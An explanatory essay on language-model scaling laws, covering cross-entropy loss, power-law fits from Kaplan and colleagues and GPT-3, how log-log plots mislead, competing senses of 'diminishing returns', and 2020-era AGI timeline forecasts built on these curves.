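# Smooth power-law loss curves as an argument against diminishing returns to scale

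## Loss, compute and power laws

A scaling law for language models is a formula that gives a model's prediction error from the resources used to train it: the size of the model, the amount of text, or the number of arithmetic operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that this error fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against training operations, with both axes logarithmic. GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI announced a few months later, stayed close to the line. Many readers took this as a reason to think that bigger models would continue to bring worthwhile gains, and some began to expect advanced AI sooner. Whether they were right depends partly on what the two axes measure and on what kind of curve looks straight on logarithmic axes.

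### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic task is to predict each token from the ones before it. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the OpenAI experiments.

Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", and count each word as one token. Suppose a model produces the following (invented) probabilities for the words that actually come next:

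| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The kettle | began | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The kettle began | to | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| The kettle began to | whistle | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The last column is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. It is close to zero for a token that the model rated as nearly certain and large for one that it rated as very unlikely. The average over the four tokens, 2.85, is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Only the probability of the correct token enters the sum, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model could have put its remaining 0.75 on "steam" or spread it over a thousand other words, and the loss on "whistle" would still be 1.39. A bad prediction at one step also doesn't affect the next, because the model always receives the true text so far.

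The loss uses a logarithm because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums. A model with a loss of 2.85 does as well as one that gives every correct token a probability of 5.8%, or one that always splits its probability evenly among about 17 tokens, including the correct one. If training doubles the probability of a correct token, the loss on that token falls by 0.69, whether the probability went from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

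The loss here is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and halving the probability assigned to a token adds exactly one bit to the loss on that token. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 2.85 nats per token is 4.11 bits per token. The choice of unit makes no substantive difference, since the conversion multiplies every loss by the same number.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a loss of ln V, where V is the vocabulary size, for a model that has learned nothing and gives all tokens the same probability. With 50,257 tokens, this is 10.8 nats. A model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero, but no model can reach that because text is partly unpredictable.

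Losses per token are comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A different tokenizer would give different losses per token for equally good predictions. In the OpenAI data, a word averaged 1.4 tokens and a token averaged 4.3 characters, so a loss of 3 nats per token was about 4.2 nats per word, or one bit per character. Jurafsky and Martin give the same warning about perplexity, the "17 equally likely tokens" measure above.

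### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which probabilities it assigns for a given text. They start at more or less arbitrary values. The training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes the average loss, works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower that loss, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with another batch. Researchers call this first, general stage of training pretraining. They measure the loss used in a scaling law on text held out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorizing.

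Three quantities describe the scale of such a run. The number of parameters, N, is the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, leaving out of the count the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because the trends came out cleaner without them. The number of training tokens, D, is the amount of text, and their full dataset held about 23 billion tokens. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole run, and a simple approximation ties it to the other two:

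C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The estimate excludes some work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, but that work was a small share of the total for most of the models in the 2020 experiments.

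Training takes so many operations that Kaplan and colleagues counted them in PF-days. One PF-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. By the formula, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one pass through 23 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 2.4 PF-days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run in its published findings, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or nearly 6 million PF-days. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows tenfold roughly every seventeen months.

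The same compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot, and the two will generally end up with different losses. A curve of loss against compute therefore depends on how the compute is split between model size and amount of text. The curve usually shows, for each amount of compute, the lowest loss that any split achieves. A training run that uses that split is called compute-optimal.

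### The power law

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For loss and compute it has the form

L = (k/C)^a

where a is the exponent and k is a constant in the same units as C. Suppose the exponent is 0.05, which is about what Kaplan and colleagues measured for compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is 0.89. A model at 4.00 nats would go to 3.57, the next tenfold increase would bring it to 3.18, and the one after that to 2.83. Each step takes off 11% of whatever loss is left. It makes no difference where on the curve one starts, and that indifference to the starting point is peculiar to power laws.

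A model with a loss of 4.00 nats does as well as one that gives each correct token a probability of 1.8%. Cutting the loss by 11%, to 3.57 nats, raises that probability to 2.8%.

One can also turn the formula round and ask what a given loss costs:

C = k / L^(1/a)

With a = 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, and doubling compute multiplies the loss by 0.97. The loss falls faster with a larger exponent. For the number of parameters, with enough data and training, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 0.95.

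The constant k is the amount of compute at which the loss would be 1 nat, if the law held that far. Kaplan and colleagues warn that its value has no fundamental meaning, because it depends on the vocabulary and the tokenizer. It also depends on the unit of loss. With an exponent of 0.05, switching from nats to bits makes k about 1,500 times larger and leaves the exponent unchanged.

### Why it plots as a straight line

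Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law gives

log L = a log k − a log C

The first term on the right is a constant, so plotting log L against log C gives a straight line. Its slope is −a, where a is the exponent, and it is negative because the loss falls as compute increases. A log-log plot shows the same line without anyone having to compute the logarithms, because equal distances on each axis stand for equal ratios. For example, the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

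You can read the exponent off a graph from any two points. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) does this with the 2020 plot of loss against compute, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 PF-days. The logarithm of 2 is 0.30 and the logarithm of a million is 6, so the exponent is 0.30 divided by 6, or 0.05.

Many later scaling laws include a constant for the part of the loss that no model could remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, for such laws, the straight line appears only after one subtracts the constant from the loss.

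Two other curves are worth having in mind for comparison. On an exponential curve, each *added* unit of compute removes a fixed percentage of the loss. On a logarithmic curve, each *multiplication* of compute removes a fixed amount of loss, in nats. Below, all three start at 4.00 nats and agree after the first tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute | Exponential | Power law (a = 0.05) | Logarithmic |
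|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 3.18 | 3.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 2.83 | 2.70 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 2.52 | 2.26 |

If loss fell exponentially, a few more orders of magnitude of compute would bring it close to zero. The logarithmic and power-law curves stay close together for a long while, because a power law with a small exponent is nearly logarithmic over a modest range. At 100 units of compute they differ by 0.05 nats, and Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in random seed at about 0.02 nats. The logarithmic curve reaches zero a little after nine orders of magnitude and then goes negative, which a loss cannot do, while the power law keeps falling by 11% with each order of magnitude.

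An exponential curve is a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, a logarithmic curve when only the horizontal axis is, and a power law when both are.

### Why a slow decline looks steady

A graph of the power-law column of that table on linear axes, ten centimetres wide with compute running from 0 to 10,000, would make progress look as if it had stopped early. The first tenfold increase in compute, which lowers the loss by 0.43 nats, would take up less than a tenth of a millimetre at the left edge. The last tenfold increase, which lowers it by only 0.31 nats, would take up nine of the ten centimetres. Anyone looking at the graph would see a steep drop followed by a long, almost level line, and would probably say that progress had stalled.

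On a log-log plot, the same numbers form a straight line. Each tenfold increase in compute has the same width, although the last takes a thousand times as much compute as the first, and each 11% cut in loss has the same height, although the cuts get smaller in nats. The line is straight because each tenfold increase reduces loss by the same ratio, but readers tend to see a constant rate, as if the same amount of added compute kept producing the same improvement.

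The choice of range for each axis adds to the effect. Forethought points out that plotting software normally clips and stretches the axes until the line runs from one corner of the frame to the other. In the 2020 plots, the horizontal axes cover several orders of magnitude and the vertical axes about half of one. This stretching makes lines with exponents of 0.05 and 0.5 look the same except for the numbers on the axes. If an order of magnitude had the same length on both axes, a line with an exponent of 0.05 would look flat to most people, since it would drop only one centimetre for every twenty it travelled, a tilt of about three degrees.

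Scientists misread log-log plots too. In *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) asked members of the Ecological Society of America to interpret graphs randomly assigned ordinary or log-log axes. On the survey's overall measure, 93% read the graphs correctly with ordinary axes, compared with 56% with log-log axes. On one question, the figures were 86% and 9%. The graphs were not loss curves, and machine-learning researchers may see log-log plots more often than ecologists do. But the ecologists had scientific training, and the 2020 plots reached a much wider audience than the specialists who drew them.

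## The 2020 evidence and the argument built on it

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published three plots side by side, showing loss falling in a straight line against model size, amount of text and compute. Each plot came from a different set of training runs, and some of the lines are based on much more evidence than others.

### Three sets of training runs

Nearly all the networks were Transformers, the design used in GPT-3 and most later language models. Kaplan and colleagues trained them on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least a modest rating, and held out 660 million tokens of it to measure the loss.

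For the size plot, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" trained networks of every size on the whole text collection until their loss had almost stopped falling. Text and training time were plentiful, so the main limit on each network was its size. For the data plot, the paper trained a 36-layer network on subsets of the collection ranging from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion, and ended each run once the loss on held-out text stopped improving.

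A training run passes through many amounts of compute, so "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" could compare networks at each amount and plot the lowest loss. The paper then corrected the compute figures, because most runs had used the same batch size (the number of tokens processed per parameter update) and this had wasted some operations. The exponent is 0.057 without the correction and 0.050 with it, and the paper recommends the corrected trend for predictions.

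| Quantity | Orders of magnitude covered | Exponent | Fall in loss for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | six | 0.076 | 16% |
| Amount of text | over two | 0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | eight | 0.050 | 11% |

Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to pay for a larger network and for more training at the same time.

The data law has by far the shortest span. The subsets of text differ in size by three orders of magnitude, but a formula combining network size and data fitted badly on the smallest one. One pass through that subset took only 40 updates, and Kaplan and colleagues suspected that training on so little text might follow different rules. The compute law spans eight orders of magnitude, though much of that range comes from networks far too small to be useful. The compute curve also has a visible lump near 10^−5 PF-days, where the best network changes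 from one layer to two. Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of the fit.

Two other findings made the lines look like a general result about scale. A network's proportions made little difference if its parameter count stayed about the same. A network of six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, and slightly less than a doubling of compute would close a gap of that size. The loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text also fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2, although none of the networks had trained on those sources. The type of network did matter somewhat. LSTMs, an older design, matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but fell behind on later ones.

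Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of any of the lines bending at the upper end, and they expected larger models to keep improving. But they said they had no theory of why the lines were straight, which made it hard to know when to trust the lines. They expected the trends to fail eventually, and very roughly calculated that this would happen at around 10,000 PF-days of compute.

### Two more orders of magnitude

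GPT-3 was a test of the compute line, though OpenAI may not have meant it mainly as one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced it that May. The model has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, its training compute was 3.15 × 10^23 operations, or about 3,640 PF-days.

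Brown and colleagues also trained seven models smaller than GPT-3 on the same number of tokens. Their graph shows the loss falling during each of these runs and adds six tiny models, the smallest with about 100,000 parameters. A small model's loss drops early and then levels off, while a larger model needs more compute before its loss drops but ends up lower. The power law describes the lower edge of all the curves taken together. They reported that this edge continued two orders of magnitude past the January results with "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law".

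The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), uses the formula for this line, L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, with compute C in PF-days. As compute rises from 36 to 3,640 PF-days, the last two orders of magnitude before GPT-3, the loss given by the formula falls from 2.16 to 1.73 nats. The law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in January, when their largest network had 1.5 billion parameters, gives 1.76 nats at 3,640 PF-days.

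That agreement looks a little better than it is, because Brown and colleagues trained on a different mixture of text, including filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia, and that difference can easily shift the loss by more than 0.03 nats. The slopes are a fairer comparison, and they are very close, at 0.048 and 0.050. The curve still worked at a hundred times the compute, which is better evidence than a good fit alone, since almost any smooth curve with two adjustable constants will roughly match the points it was fitted to.

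The evidence for the last order of magnitude of compute comes from a single training run, though. The second-largest model had 13 billion parameters and used about a thirteenth of GPT-3's compute.

### What the doubters had seen

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), which came out the month before GPT-3, argued that larger language models were bringing diminishing returns, especially for their cost. Its example was LAMBADA, a test in which a model must use a whole paragraph to predict the last word. GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), Nvidia's Megatron-LM (8.3 billion) and Microsoft's Turing-NLG (17 billion) scored within a few points of one another, and none got above 68%. The paper concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

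They also wanted researchers to move on to models that see, act in a physical or simulated world, and take part in social life, because they thought text leaves out much of what people need to understand it. A model that has only read about oranges and baseballs may learn that both roll, but probably not how hard one can squeeze them.

Brown and colleagues quoted the sentence about the path forward and replied that scaling still looked promising. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA with no examples, about eight points above Turing-NLG, and 86.4% with several solved examples before each question.

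The examples matter because LAMBADA, in its plain form, partly tests whether a model can infer the task's rules. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be the last word of the sentence, so an ordinary language model gives some probability to words that would continue the passage well without ending the sentence. Fill-in-the-blank examples remove this ambiguity, and with them even a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat Turing-NLG, which is six times its size. The test's format therefore probably explains some of the plateau that Bisk and colleagues had seen and some of GPT-3's gain. Size mattered to the gain too, since the examples raised the largest model's score by ten points and lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty. A significant minority of the LAMBADA passages had appeared in GPT-3's training text, but Brown and colleagues checked and judged the effect on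 the score negligible.

The plateau was weak evidence even before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues put the gain from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG at 1.5 points for a doubling of size. Under the January size law, a doubling lowers the loss by only 5%, so a small gain is roughly what one would expect even if both models followed the law exactly. Going from 17 to 175 billion parameters should lower the loss by about 16%. These figures don't address the claim that text leaves things out, such as how an orange feels, which a model could fail to learn even if it had the top score on LAMBADA.

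Branwen had looked at much the same models and reached a similar conclusion about scale. Results from Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Google's T5 and others suggested to Branwen that the curves had already started to bend, despite what the scaling papers reported, and that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was well past that size. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Branwen expanded considerably in July according to the newsletter *July 2020 News* (2020), openly reverses that view: "the scaling curves still are not bending!"

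What impressed Branwen was that the gains had neither stopped nor begun to demand impossible increases in scale. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to train. Branwen thought that models with trillions of parameters were feasible for $10 million to $100 million, and would be worth building. The essay also quotes a joke by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, that extrapolating from GPT-3 gives the answer to life, the universe and everything as 4.398 trillion parameters. (That is 2 to the power of 42.)

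Branwen also estimated that a successor with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would, if the trend held, have a loss of 1.24 nats, 28% lower than GPT-3's. By Branwen's reckoning, GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and had gained a great deal of ability in the process. Branwen did not know what a further reduction of nearly 30% would bring, and added that nobody else seemed to know either.

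The calculation mixes units, since the 3.3 is in bits and the 1.73 is in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.30, which is also what the January size law gives for 1.5 billion parameters, so the fall to GPT-3 was about 25%. If anything, the correction helps Branwen's case, because a further fall of 28% then looks like another step of the same size as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. In 2022, Branwen still maintained in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the curves had not bent.

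### The argument in four steps

The reasoning that Branwen and others built on these results can be set out like this:

1. Over the fitted range, loss has followed a straight line on a log-log plot against compute.
2. The line will continue over the scales that budgets can reach.
3. So returns to scale are not diminishing in the sense that matters.
4. Lower loss brings greater ability.

If all of this is right, a company can get a more capable model by spending more money, without waiting for a new idea. Progress in AI would then depend much less on new ideas than most researchers assumed in 2020, and the people who set budgets would decide much of the field's future.

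Step 1 is a measurement, and GPT-3 extended it from about eight orders of magnitude to about ten. Step 2 is a forecast, and it can fail either because the line bends or because nobody pays for the next few orders of magnitude while the line is still straight.

The argument depends heavily on the last few words of step 3. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that there are diminishing returns to scale, because the trends are power laws, while Branwen wrote that GPT-3 had not run into diminishing returns. Both were describing the same trend line, and they did not disagree about where it went.

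The first three steps concern only how well a model predicts tokens, and step 4 connects that to things people want. Brown and colleagues raised the worry that a model might lower its loss by picking up irrelevant quirks of its training text, and they offered their benchmark results in answer. Branwen went further and argued that the last reductions in loss would be the most valuable.

The doubters of 2020 doubted different steps of the argument. Branwen's earlier view denied step 2. The complaint by Bisk and colleagues was mostly about step 4, because LAMBADA measures ability rather than loss. Their plateau could have been real even if the loss was still falling as predicted.

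The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote out a close relative of the argument in July 2021 and published it, as an unfinished draft, that November. *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) calls it "the enthusiast's argument" and credits Branwen and another writer, bmk, with versions of it. It has four points too:

- More compute and data will keep lowering the loss, with no new concepts needed.
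- The loss might go on falling until only the true unpredictability of text is left.
- A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
- The loss falls fast enough, for the scale anyone can afford, to make models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three points and balked at the last. Suppose that enough scale really does turn a language model into a general intelligence. The projections matter a great deal if one more order of magnitude makes a model noticeably smarter, and hardly at all if that takes a hundred. Nothing in the loss curve settles which it is. Enthusiasts usually answered that it had already happened, because GPT-3 was plainly smarter than GPT-2, and nostalgebraist pointed out that the most common form of the argument relies entirely on that one comparison.

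This is a stronger requirement than step 4 as stated above. Lower loss could always bring greater ability, but too slowly to matter to anyone alive today. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive depends on how fast ability improves.

### What it did to forecasts

To predict from this argument when advanced AI will arrive, a forecaster also has to guess how much more compute it would need and how soon someone would pay for that compute. Several people tried to make such predictions in the months after GPT-3 was released.

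Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, was among the quickest to respond to GPT-3. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, published in July 2020, Jones worried that companies could already build something orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3 and had not done so only because they hadn't realised it was possible. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. The post also imagines systems a thousand times larger that might design better algorithms and hardware. Jones said explicitly that all this assumed performance would keep improving, and hoped things would slow down if a thousandfold increase produced no obvious rival to humans.

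In August, users of the forum LessWrong posted probability distributions for the arrival of human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020). The researcher Ethan Perez set out the most detailed route from scaling to a date. Perez gave a 25% chance to AGI that came from scaling up and combining existing methods, and built the figure from three stages:

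| Stage | Chance of success | Time needed (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with human-level language ability | 3/4 | 2.5 years |
| Adding vision | 2/3 | 4 more years |
| Adding the ability to act, for example on web pages | 1/2 | 2 more years |

The first stage repeats the 2020 argument almost word for word. Perez wrote that developers could "predictably improve" language models by making them larger, that a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3 was feasible before hardware became a serious obstacle, and that modelling tricks might be worth another factor of a hundred. If this route worked, Perez expected AGI between 2024 and 2037, with a median of 2029. Perez gave this route a probability of 25% and gave the other 75% to the possibility that AGI needs several fundamental breakthroughs, spreading that probability evenly over the rest of the century and leaving 15% for after 2100.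 Perez therefore regarded gains from scale as predictable, but still thought it three times as likely that scale would not be enough as that it would.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another contributor, reasoned similarly and was a little bolder, putting 30% on the scaling route. Kokotajlo thought that if five more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years. The forecast's median was late 2034.

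A third contributor's forecast depended heavily on whether existing machine learning was assumed to scale all the way to AGI. The forecaster started from the field's beginning, at a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College, and applied the rule of thumb that anything has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. This gave a median of 64 more years, or 2084. Assuming that existing machine learning would scale, the forecaster put even odds on AGI arriving between 2028 and 2045.

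The thread's combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047. That is much later than Perez's 2029, but *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* notes that multiple participants gave a non-trivial probability to reaching AGI by scaling GPT-3.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of 2020, estimating when the compute needed for transformative AI would become affordable. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls the September 2020 forecast as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Cotra had done most of the work before GPT-3 came out, so these numbers are more useful as a baseline for the period than as a sign of what GPT-3 changed.

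None of these people published a forecast from just before GPT-3 alongside one from just after, so the forecasts show what people who took the argument seriously believed in 2020 but are poor evidence of how far it had changed their views. Jones did describe a "massive update", and changed careers over it to work on AI safety. Nine months later, Jones had decided that this reaction was an outlier, knew of nobody else who had dropped everything, and called the original post "shrill". No company had announced anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones now thought such an announcement very unlikely within 18 months of the post, but still saw a tenfold increase as a substantial possibility.

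Kokotajlo also looked back after a year, but moved the other way. His median was now 2030, about four years earlier than before, although he put somewhat less probability on the years up to 2025. Neither he nor Jones had come to doubt that the line would stay straight, but both had found that money and machinery were harder to get than they had thought. Jones had found it much harder than expected to convince the people who controlled budgets, and Kokotajlo had realised that four or more further orders of magnitude would require new chip factories.

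## What "diminishing returns" can mean

Kaplan and colleagues could find diminishing returns in the same trend where Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, found none, because the phrase has several meanings. People who argue about scaling often slide from one to another. At least five are in use:

- Each added unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the unit before it.
- Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by fewer nats than the previous one.
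- Larger models do worse than the curve fitted to smaller models predicted.
- The loss flattens out towards a floor, and further compute hardly lowers it at all.
- Each further dollar brings less of practical value.

Kaplan and colleagues used "diminishing returns" to mean that each added unit of scale brings a smaller gain. They also used it to mean that the loss curve flattens, which they warned would happen if either model size or data grows while the other stays fixed.

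Branwen was comparing GPT-3 with a January forecast, which it matched almost exactly. In a short 2024 post, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Branwen wrote that "diminishing returns" really means doing "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws". By that definition, GPT-3 showed no diminishing returns.

### What the straight line guarantees

The fitted line for GPT-3 and the smaller models in its family is L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is loss and C is training compute in PF-days. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) gives it in the equivalent form L = (k/C)^0.048, where k is 347 million PF-days.

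The table lists points on the line from 1 to 100,000 PF-days. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The final column gives the probability a model would have to assign to every correct token to get that row's loss.

| Compute (PF-days) | Loss (nats) | Fall from the row above | Marginal gain (nats per PF-day) | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
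| 1 | 2.57 | – | 0.12 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.011 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 2.06 | 0.24 | 0.00099 | 12.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.84 | 0.22 | 0.000089 | 15.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.65 | 0.19 | 0.0000079 | 19.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.48 | 0.17 | 0.0000007 | 22.8% |

The marginal gain is the fall in loss per extra unit of compute, when the extra amount is small. On a power law with exponent a, 1% more compute lowers the loss by about a%. The loss therefore falls by aL/100, and the extra compute that achieved this is C/100. Dividing one by the other gives

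marginal gain = aL/C

The derivative of L = (k/C)^a with respect to C is −aL/C. Because L also shrinks as C grows, the marginal gain falls slightly faster than compute rises, by a factor of about 11 for each tenfold increase. At 10 PF-days, lowering the loss by a hundredth of a nat takes just under one more PF-day. At GPT-3's scale it takes about 440 more, which would cost some $600,000 if the whole run cost the $5 million that Branwen guessed.

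Any falling power law has diminishing returns per unit of compute, and a larger exponent makes them diminish faster. If the exponent were 1, doubling the compute would halve the loss. That would be a far better curve than GPT-3's, yet each tenfold increase in compute would divide the marginal gain by 100 rather than 11. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) presents the point as a warning to people with limited resources, for whom a badly divided budget gets more expensive as models grow. That is sensible advice, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-3's line is a bad one.

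The fall per tenfold step also shrinks, from 0.27 nats to 0.17, because each step removes the same 10.5% of a smaller loss. But this pattern depends on measuring in nats. The equivalent probability in the last column rises by 2.4 percentage points in the first step and 3.6 in the last, and its gains would keep growing until the loss neared 1 nat. The same five steps therefore show diminishing returns in nats and increasing returns in probability, though neither scale measures what a model can do.

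A straight log-log line rules out two of the five meanings over the range where it stays straight. Larger models are not falling behind the fitted curve, because they lie on it, and the loss is not visibly flattening towards a floor, because that would bend the line. The line does not show the practical value of a dollar, because neither axis measures value.

Falling behind a forecast is also different from flattening. The line could bend to an exponent of 0.03 and continue straight from there, leaving the loss higher than the old fit predicted but with no sign of a floor. And if the fitted formula already includes a floor, the loss can flatten as predicted.

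### Some harder cases

Applying the five meanings to other curves makes their differences easier to see. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which the loss stays on GPT-3's line and a small further fall makes some product good enough to sell.

| | Pure power law | Logarithmic curve | Plateau | Small fall that makes a product usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less per added unit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
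| Fewer nats per tenfold increase | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worse than the fitted power law | No | No, better | Yes | No |
| Flattening towards a floor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Less value per dollar | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | No |

People usually mean "logarithmic returns" as a complaint, but a logarithmic loss curve would fall faster than the power-law curve OpenAI found. If every tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by the same 0.27 nats as the first, the loss at 100,000 PF-days would be 1.23 rather than 1.48. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This would mean that each added unit of resources brings a smaller gain, while each tenfold increase brings the same gain. The claim is hard to test because intelligence in this sense has no agreed unit.

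Value can keep rising when loss plateaus, even though a plateau has diminishing returns in all four of the senses that concern loss. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then adapted them to classify photographs. The classification loss kept falling as a power law of model size, even at sizes where the image-generation loss was approaching its floor. The last small reductions in generation loss may have come from learning much of what was useful for classification.

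The usable product is the reverse case, where value jumps while the loss falls only slightly. Imagine an office that will buy a drafting tool only if nine drafts in ten need no correction. A model with GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats falls slightly short, so the office pays nothing. On GPT-3's loss curve, getting to 1.70 takes 44% more compute, or roughly $2 million at GPT-3's prices. If that reduction happens to bring the tool up to the office's threshold, the extra $2 million produces all the revenue, after the first $5 million produced none. Loss curves don't show how often real products have thresholds like this, because that is a question about ability.

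### The case that scaling is inefficient

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the fullest case that these curves show small gains for the resources used. In *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025, he measures accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss counts as doubling the accuracy. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy. The parameters required grow as the 13th power and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind.

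GPT-3's line is a little shallower, so halving the loss takes about 1.9 million times the compute (2^(1/0.048)). Ord told 80,000 Hours that AI developers had already managed one such halving, that the next would need another millionfold increase in compute, and that by the one after that "probably it's game over".

Ord also compares successive GPT models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was plainly better than the last, but one would hope for a noticeable improvement in almost anything from using 70 times the resources. Ord thinks that if any other method kept needing such increases for each visible improvement, people would take this as proof that it was not scaling.

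Later measurements have not made the exponents much larger. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits an exponent of 0.044 to its own training runs, or 0.065 when the fit allows for a loss floor. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) puts the typical range at 0.05 to 0.10 and calls the result unsustainable. Even at 0.10, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. That paper reserves the word "wall" for the worse case of a negative exponent, where adding data would make the model's predictions less accurate.

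Critics also point to test scores. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and estimates that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points. In its fit, each tenfold increase yields a gain about 70% smaller than the last, compared with about 10% smaller on GPT-3's loss line. But scores can't exceed 100%, and the fitted curve levels off near 95%. A model that already scores 90% can't improve much on that exam, however much it improves elsewhere, so the slowdown is weak evidence about returns to scale in general.

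Ord's arithmetic about loss is right, but halving is an odd target. Halving GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats would bring it to 0.87, which may be below the lowest loss any model can reach. A milder version of his complaint still holds, since even a 10% cut in loss takes roughly ten times the compute. The 20th power also depends on treating the reciprocal of the loss as accuracy. Between 1 and 100,000 PF-days, that measure rises by a factor of 1.7, while the equivalent probability triples. Ord concludes that the laws demonstrate "poor but predictable scaling" of the technical measures, but he allows that the effects on the world may scale much better and does not claim to have shown that scaling is a waste of money.

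### Budgets that grow by multiplication

Ord also explains why people such as Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's research in 2020, were so impressed by these curves. Training runs then cost little compared with what a large company could afford. It was still feasible to do a run thousands of times larger than any previous one, and it would be worth the money if it led to systems that could replace more than half of all human labour.

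The main reply to the charge of inefficiency is that compute has been multiplying, as a power law requires for continued gains. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on November 5, estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020, or four of the tenfold steps in the table above. Compute has grown fivefold a year, which is the product of a 3.5-fold annual increase in the cost of training and a 1.49-fold annual increase in chip performance per dollar.

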